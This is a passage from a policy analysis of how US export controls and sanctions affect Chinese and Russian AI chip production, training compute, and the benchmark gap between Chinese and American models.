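Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, from the 950 in 2026 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. That is a fourfold gain, of which denser transistors will supply a factor of about 1.2. Most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger dies lower yields, and a package with more parts is more likely to fail and wastes more working silicon when it does. Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's relative strengths, because companies such as JCET have experience with it.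 But TSMC is also moving to much larger packages for Nvidia.

Customers get less out of Huawei's chips because its software platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

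DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only to run models for users, according to TechNode (2026). The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, software no longer rules out large-scale training on Chinese hardware, though it may still make such training slow and expensive. CANN should also improve as more developers use it and report its faults.

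### Larger clusters and stacked logic

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs over one fast network, with the computing power of about 290 H100s. Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 chips, equal to about 180 H100s if they are B300s. Huawei's system therefore has about 60% more theoretical computing power, but it needs more than five times as many chips. The next version is due in late 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips.

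At that size the network becomes a weakness. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data to each other at full speed at once. Huawei's 8,192 chips sit in racks of 64, and traffic between distant racks has to share connections that can become congested. The system works well only if the software keeps the chips that exchange the most data close together. It should suit models made of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each word, because the messages between the parts are very small. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

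Building bigger clusters also does not ease the chip shortage. All 320,000 of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 of the new systems.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another and join them with dense copper connections, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor, from 2026, is 54% denser than the previous one and uses 41% less power.

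AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are bigger and hotter. A stack needs two working dies, so if 70% of small phone dies work, about half of the stacks will. At the same defect rate, about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 1% to 2% of the stacks. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, with far smaller transistors. Epoch AI calculates that this would give Nvidia's chips nearly four times the density of the Ascend chips of that time.

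### From a memory problem to a chip problem

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It breaks Nvidia's lead over Huawei into differences in usable memory and in computing power per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined | about 200 times | about 100 times |

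The first gap shrinks as CXMT expands and wastes fewer dies. The second grows because Nvidia's new chips do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting from memory to the chips themselves by 2028, when the two gaps will be nearly equal. Huawei could add more logic for each gigabyte of memory, but SMIC's capacity might then become the limit.

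The forecast depends heavily on the memory of one chip, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If the chip has a terabyte, Nvidia's lead per gigabyte would be only about 2.3 times, the combined lead would be about 25 times, and memory would be by far Huawei's larger problem in 2028. The worldwide memory shortage makes the smaller sizes more likely.

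If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### How the forecasts have held up

| Forecast | Huawei's chips in 2025 | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
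|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, on Chinese HBM alone | Not given |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

Patel and colleagues' estimate differs from Epoch AI's almost entirely because the two include chips with different kinds of memory. Epoch AI counts 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which is close to Patel and colleagues' figure. But Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, and they thought ordinary memory was unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI adds 430,000 chips that use leftover and smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 that use ordinary memory and 80,000 that use newly smuggled HBM. McGuire did not model memory. He took the high end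 of published estimates for 2025, assumed steady growth, and doubled the result for his high case.

For 2025, Patel and colleagues were right. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, twice McGuire's median and four times the 200,000 that the US Commerce Department had predicted for all of China. For 2026, the evidence favours Epoch AI, because the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. That would be nearly double its 2025 shipments, whereas Patel and colleagues expected output to fall. They were still right that HBM would be scarce, since half of the new chips don't use it.

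In any case, China is short of AI chips. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China. McGuire and Epoch AI agree that Huawei's output in 2026 is very small compared with Nvidia's. Even McGuire's high case, with twice as many Huawei chips as his median, gives Huawei a share of only 4%.

McGuire's warning about imports has held up less well. He calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. McGuire also thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but Beijing has since turned away most of the better chips too.

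Forecasts for 2027 and later may underestimate Huawei. The company presented an accelerated chip roadmap in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). But a faster roadmap does not give Huawei more memory.

### China's own chipmaking machines

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main limit on how small SMIC can make its transistors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

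Even if the machine made a working chip, it might not be ready for a factory, where it has to print thousands of wafers a week with very few errors. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines to research institutes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. China could move faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026), a commentary, argues that this machine should worry Washington more than chip sales do. That may be right for the 2030s, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to make a difference before then.

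China is closer to replacing other foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and that SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, both to use and to take apart. In March 2026 the Chinese company Naura unveiled a machine for bonding stacked dies.

China can still buy most of what it needs for stacking abroad. Epoch AI finds that the controls do not cover the bonding machines made by Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei will need vertical connections through silicon to stack three or more layers, and the controls do cover some of the tools that make them.

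## Have the controls slowed China's AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by much less than the shortage of chips would suggest. In most tests during 2026, the best Chinese models trailed American models by four to eight months, close to the average gap since 2023. The clearest reports of delays date only from November 2026. That month the United States restricted chip rentals abroad, while American developers were also making it harder for rivals to learn from their models.

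### What would count as evidence?

The effect of the controls is the difference between the models China has and those it would have built with free access to chips. Nobody can observe the second group. A gap of seven months could mean that the controls did nothing, if China would have been that far behind anyway, or that they worked, if China would otherwise have caught up.

The best-known index of the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, so it has no baseline from before the first China rules of October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month after those rules. The rules also did not take full effect at once, because Chinese companies kept buying the H800 and then the H20 legally, and smuggled or rented better chips. Chips keep working for years, so a model released in 2025 may have been trained on chips bought before the 2023 rules, which makes its performance weak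 evidence of their effect.

The French developer Mistral, which can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, offers a rough comparison. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, Mistral's Medium 3 model of May 2025 scores 135, while the version of R1 that DeepSeek released the same month scores 142. Access to chips is not enough to keep up, and Chinese developers have strengths that the controls do not affect. The comparison cannot show more than this, because Mistral had much less money than Alibaba or ByteDance.

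More direct evidence would connect a particular shortage to a particular delay, such as a developer postponing a model after losing its chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers often measure the gap in months. They take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. The main estimates differ in the tests they use:

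| Who measured | Tests | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks, from 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including software and science | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four fields | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

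*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI found a smaller average gap in 2026 of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this is also roughly the gap between the US and China.

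The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. CAISI's July results, in percent, show how widely the gap varies:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
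| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Every model scores near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it no longer shows which is better. PortBench is harder, and no developer can have trained on its questions because CAISI has never published them. The Chinese models score little more than half as much as the American ones on PortBench. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

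This is a reason to be careful with claims that the gap has disappeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%. GLM-5.2 is also within 2% of Mythos Preview on the science questions above, but it is 48% behind on PortBench.

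Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12.

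A week after the release, British and American government testers published very different hacking results. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

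Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot took 93 days to match an American model on one index, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on another, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. On the first index, Amazon took 177 days to match Fable 5 with its open-weight model, Ergo. Amazon has no trouble buying chips, so a lag of several months can have causes other than export controls.

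The gap has not widened steadily since 2023, and on some tests it has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

Even if Chinese models stay the same number of months behind, the difference in ability can grow if the leading models improve faster. In July 2025, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, while DeepSeek's newest model scored 145. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so the 2-point difference in July may be noise, but the 9-point difference at the end of the year is probably real.

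### Do Chinese developers run short of compute?

Several Chinese AI developers have said publicly that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI put vast amounts into research. Executives may like to blame chips for a weak product, but a remark in DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3.2 model is more specific and harder to dismiss. DeepSeek wrote that the model had less knowledge of the world than its American rivals because it had been trained with less compute.

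Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support this. Some are rough, especially for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

| Model | Release | Operations used in training | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
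| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

In late 2025, leading Chinese developers were still training with less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023, but they were using it far more efficiently. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within 2 points of Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute. So compute seems to be scarce in China, but a developer that follows the leaders by some months can manage with much less of it.

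Chinese developers have also kept their scarce Nvidia chips for training. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and Nvidia's to train them. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei chips and failed, which suggests that those chips are less suited to training than Nvidia's.

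Reports about the new rule on remote access are more specific. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and that the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. All of these claims come from unnamed insiders, and the warnings about 2027 are forecasts.

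A calculation of training compute shows that Moonshot has reason to worry. The usual estimate is six operations per token (a word or part of a word) of training text for each weight the model uses at one time. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, but with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The roughly 750 H100s that a data centre may use without a licence to serve Chinese customers would need almost a year at 40% of their peak speed, not counting failed experiments or the later stages of training.

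Spending is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because companies spend less when they have fewer paying customers as well as when they cannot buy enough chips. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so it could not have paid for a cluster as large as those of American companies out of its sales, even if it could have bought the chips legally.

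### What DeepSeek proved

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that succeeded despite the controls. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139, level with Grok 3, which xAI released a month later and trained with almost 90 times as much compute.

DeepSeek's technical paper on V3 explains how the company reduced the computing needed to train the model. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. This cuts the arithmetic by about 95% compared with using every weight. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 H800s. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is a rental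 price for that run and excludes staff, earlier experiments and buying a cluster.

The H800's slow links caused some of the extra work. A model divided into specialised parts has to send a lot of data between chips, so DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic and scheduled the rest of the work so that calculation and communication overlapped. Because of the 2022 rule, DeepSeek had to do some extra engineering and had about 15% fewer processing units on each chip for calculation.

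That is a small penalty, but it comes from using chips sold through a loophole that BIS closed in October 2023. DeepSeek showed that good engineers could build an excellent model with about two thousand of Nvidia's best processors and slower links between them, but not that they could do so without such processors.

Once a developer publishes its efficient methods, anyone else can use them too. An American company can combine DeepSeek's methods with 50 times as many chips, so efficiency closes the gap only while the leaders have not copied the methods or cannot make good use of more compute. Chinese developers have kept working on efficiency anyway. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

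Huawei's chips help indirectly, since DeepSeek's plan to run its models on them would free Nvidia chips for training.

### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) connects this with American policy, arguing that anyone who might lose access to foreign chips and services has more use for a model they can copy, adapt and run themselves.

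To test this, they counted "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer forks a project by copying it into their own account, usually to use or change it. They tracked weekly forks for five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each week with the one just before the event.

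After the events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 143 per thousand projects in the series for China and by 12 per thousand in the series for the United States. The difference was largest around the export rules that directly restricted compute, as one would expect if the controls were the cause.

Jin and colleagues rightly describe this only as an association. They infer a programmer's country from the time of day of each fork, counting the first 18 hours as Chinese and the last six as American. GitHub normally records times in UTC. If the study uses those times, its "Chinese" hours include the European working day and much of the American morning. A worldwide surge of interest would then raise the Chinese series more than the American one, though having three times as many hours would not by itself explain a twelvefold difference.

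The timing of the rules also makes the study's results harder to interpret. The week before the October 2022 rule was a national holiday in China, so activity would have risen afterwards in any case. Less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, DeepSeek released V3, which gave programmers a much better reason to copy Chinese AI projects than the rule did. The study also compares against projects unrelated to language models, which should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of V3.

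In the second part of the study, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms connected with saving compute, such as compressing models, reducing memory use and running models on phones. After the third quarter of 2022, the number of such papers grew faster in China than in the United States. This fits the idea that scarcity shapes what researchers study. But the study compared the number of these papers, not their share of all AI papers, and Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, so some of the rise would have happened without any change of emphasis.

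Even if the controls caused both changes, neither would show whether the controls made Chinese models better or worse. Programmers, for example, may copy open models because they lack access to something better.

### Learning from American models

A small gap could also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Learning from those answers takes less work than solving the problems from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

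Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The official has a reason to favour an explanation in which the controls worked and China cheated, while the developers' side has a reason to reject it.

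The test results fit distillation without proving it. A model trained on another model's answers should do best on common tasks, where it has seen many good answers, and worse on tasks where those answers are rare or blocked. Kimi K3 was near the top in building web pages and far behind in writing software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American developers block many hacking requests on their public services, so Moonshot could hardly have collected answers to them. But a developer that tuned its model for popular benchmarks, or lacked the compute for long training on hard problems, would get similar results.

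Recent events are better evidence that distillation is valuable to Chinese AI companies. One of Reuters' sources attributes part of GLM-5.5's delay to stronger American safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

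If Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models, they are benefiting from American compute, and the gap understates how far the controls have set back their ability to advance alone. China's best models would also depend on progress in the United States, because a model trained on another model's outputs rarely gets far ahead of it.

### Failure, smaller scale or delay?

In the summer of 2026, after almost four years of restrictions, Chinese models were no further behind than their average since 2023. Critics who say the controls failed can cite this record, and it is good evidence against Sullivan's hope of "as large of a lead as possible". It does not show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese developers had very little compute and would very likely have done better with ten times as much.

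Another view is that the controls limit how much China can do with AI more than how good its best model is. Training one good model takes a few thousand chips for a few months, and a government or large company can always give its best team priority. Running the model for hundreds of millions of people and trying many research ideas at once take far more chips. Lin's complaint about customers using up Alibaba's compute fits this view, as does Caixin's count of 50 major American models to China's 30.

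Chinese models can be cheap to use even if their developers are short of chips. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company short of chips would normally charge more, but DeepSeek's designs need little compute per answer, and its prices don't show how many customers it could serve. Publishing the weights also gets round the shortage, because foreign users can run the models on their own chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia hardware that Z.ai could not legally import. The shortage therefore limits Chinese companies' own services more than the spread of their models.

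The controls may also work with a delay, as old chips wear out and the US government closes loopholes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers in November 2026 as suddenly losing methods they had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as long as nine months, one month more than CAISI measured in May. Supporters of the controls can always explain a small gap by saying that the effect is still to come, so this view can be tested only if they specify when the effect should appear.

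Moonshot's next release may help show how much the loss of rented chips matters. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual six-month interval Kimi K4 would follow in about January 2027. If K4 arrives on time and performs well on unpublished tests, the loss will have mattered less than insiders feared. A release in mid-2027 would be consistent with a delayed effect of the controls, but stronger safeguards against distillation could cause the same delay. The two measures came so close together that outsiders will struggle to separate their effects.

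## What have sanctions done to Russia's AI programme?

Sanctions have hurt Russia's AI developers more than export controls have hurt China's. Russia has no advanced chip factory, and its developers have found no large foreign supplier to replace Nvidia. Its five main publicly known AI supercomputers all predate the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and together have about as much computing power as 1,600 Nvidia H100s. Smugglers have brought in newer chips since then, but the flow seems to have shrunk sharply by 2026. The damage is greatest for companies that train their own models, because anyone in Russia who only needs to use a model can still download a Chinese one.

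### The programme and its machines

Two companies lead Russian AI. Sber, the country's largest bank, is mostly state-owned. It launched its GigaChat model in April 2023, and Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, launched YandexGPT a month later. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the Kremlin hopes AI will raise productivity and make up for a shortage of workers. President Putin wants the AI infrastructure to be "sovereign", or under Russian control.

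Both companies bought Nvidia chips freely before the war. The table converts the chips in their five machines to H100-equivalents, using peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Supercomputer | Owner | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents | World rank, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100s | 502 | 19 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100s | 343 | 36 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100s | 346 | 40 |
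| Christofari Neo | Sber | 792 A100s | 250 | 43 |
| Christofari | Sber | 1,200 V100s | 152 | 72 |

These were respectable machines at the time. Yandex's three together had almost 3,800 A100s, compared with 6,080 in the research cluster that Meta announced in January 2022. By late 2026 the world's largest AI site, Colossus 2, had about a thousand times the computing power of Yandex's three machines combined.

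The government's target is modest by comparison. Its AI strategy, revised in February 2024, calls for the combined speed of Russian supercomputers to rise from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) The 2022 figure matches the combined speed, in 64-bit arithmetic, of the seven Russian machines on the November 2021 world ranking. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 15,000 of them would meet the 2030 target. Huawei's Horinger site alone has more than five times as much AI computing power as that many H100s.

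### How good are the models?

In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra. The model has 702 billion weights and uses 36 billion of them at a time, much like DeepSeek-V3, whose design Sber adopted. Sber says it trained the weights from scratch.

Sber reported a score of about 56% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had reported 59% for V3 eleven months earlier, and OpenAI about 54% for GPT-4o in May 2024. That puts Sber roughly a year behind China and a year and a half behind the United States. Developers don't all use the same set of GPQA questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

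The comparison also understates how far GigaChat trails the best models, because all three models answer without reasoning at length first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which does reason first, came out the same month as the GigaChat preview and scored 92%. Sber may have narrowed the gap since then. It presented new versions of GigaChat on 26 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report.

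Yandex has relied on foreign models more directly. It began training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, from the published weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. T-Bank, a large online bank, also built its models on Qwen. Starting from existing weights saves most of the compute that a new model needs. Chinese developers, many of them using Nvidia chips, have done that computation for these Russian companies.

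On 29 September 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, and Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged that Russia trails both China and the United States in AI, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Gref said that developing AI in Russia was very difficult under current conditions. Ukrainian drones did not hit the two companies' data centres until October, so the strikes cannot explain the lag.

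Many Russian businesses need much less computing power than a leading AI developer. *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), based on interviews by the research arm of the Russian technology publication CNews, found that most customers wanted balanced systems for running models rather than the largest GPU clusters. A bank or factory can still download a Chinese open model and run it on a few servers, although sanctions make those servers expensive.

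### Why Russia cannot make its own

Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, mostly produces chips at 180 to 90 nanometres. The industry's leaders moved past 90 nanometres about twenty years ago. Intel's 2004 Pentium 4, a 90-nanometre chip, had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly a hundredth of the density SMIC achieves today.

A 90-nanometre chip as large as a lithography machine can print, about 850 square millimetres, would therefore have a little under a billion transistors. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion, so matching that number would take almost 60 of these dies. Together they would use far more electricity than an A100 and spend much of their time passing data to one another.

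Baikal Electronics and MCST, which designs the Elbrus processors, used to design their chips in Russia and have TSMC make them on its 28- and 16-nanometre processes. TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. This was a severe loss for Russian makers of computers and ordinary servers. It mattered less for training AI, because Baikal and Elbrus chips are general-purpose processors and Russian developers were already training on Nvidia's GPUs.

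To catch up, Russia would need chipmaking machines that it can no longer buy abroad and has not yet built itself. In 2022 the government drew up a plan to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. In 2024 a Russian centre finished a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a mid-1990s standard. China still struggles to make enough good AI chips despite having had access to ASML's immersion machines for years, and Russia is starting from much further back.

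In October 2026 a government working group proposed letting critical infrastructure and state information systems use foreign GPUs because Russia lacks domestic ones, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026). The digital ministry replied that other agencies would have to agree and that the systems must stay secure. The change would lift Russia's own restriction on these GPUs, but operators would still have to obtain them.

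### How many Nvidia chips have reached Russia?

Russia legalised "parallel imports" in 2022, which lets traders bring in foreign-branded goods without the manufacturer's consent, though the trade may still break American or European law. Kodik, a Russian AI company, says that the number of GPU servers arriving this way fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that delivery times rose from two months to six (CNews, *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов*, 2026). These figures come from one company and cover one channel, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

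Customs records suggest a smaller trade to begin with. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports a finding by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Russian companies had bought that much in Nvidia products since the invasion began. More than 300 companies supplied the goods, from countries including the UAE, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most made only one sale. The money would have bought about 3,800 H100s at $30,000 each, but the real number must be lower because the goods included other Nvidia products.

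The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Two thousand eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each would cost $800 million, about seven times the total Yle found for the whole war. Kodik may be counting servers with one or two cheap graphics cards. Customs forms may also list servers under Dell or Super Micro, so a search for Nvidia products would miss them.

Sber probably has more chips than it has disclosed, judging by the size of GigaChat. If Sber trained the model's 36 billion active weights on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the run needed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Sber's two known supercomputers together have the power of about 400 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would have needed more than seven months to finish the run, even if they did no experiments and served no customers in that time.

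Some sellers advertise openly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Runli Tech, a company in the Chinese city of Foshan that posts Russian-language offers on the messaging service Telegram. In October 2026 Runli offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, then in Malaysia, for delivery through Hong Kong. At eight chips per server, they would match the computing power of all five supercomputers in the table above.

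An advertisement does not prove that the seller has the goods or that anyone bought them. However, WireScreen, which sells data to corporate compliance departments, found trade records showing that Runli had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years. On 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access took effect, Runli warned its customers that having GPUs in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that they could be legally re-exported.

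The Nvidia scandal also seems to have disrupted supply through China. According to RBC-Ukraine, the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus found that intermediaries who had been sending H100s and H200s to Russia ran short around the time Jensen Huang resigned. They tried to order from an American company, which refused because it feared prosecution.

Enforcement is only one possible reason for the decline that Kodik reports. Chinese companies want the same smuggled chips and can pay very high prices for them, so a reseller in Hong Kong has less reason to sell to Russia. Russia's own government has also made hardware harder to get. CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026) attributes shortages of memory and other equipment to an industry ministry order that limited imports of components. The authorities were urgently preparing to relax the order in October.

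### Why has China not filled the gap?

China supplies most of the other electronics Russia imports, so Huawei would be the obvious replacement for Nvidia. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese-made chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive, AsiaOne reports.

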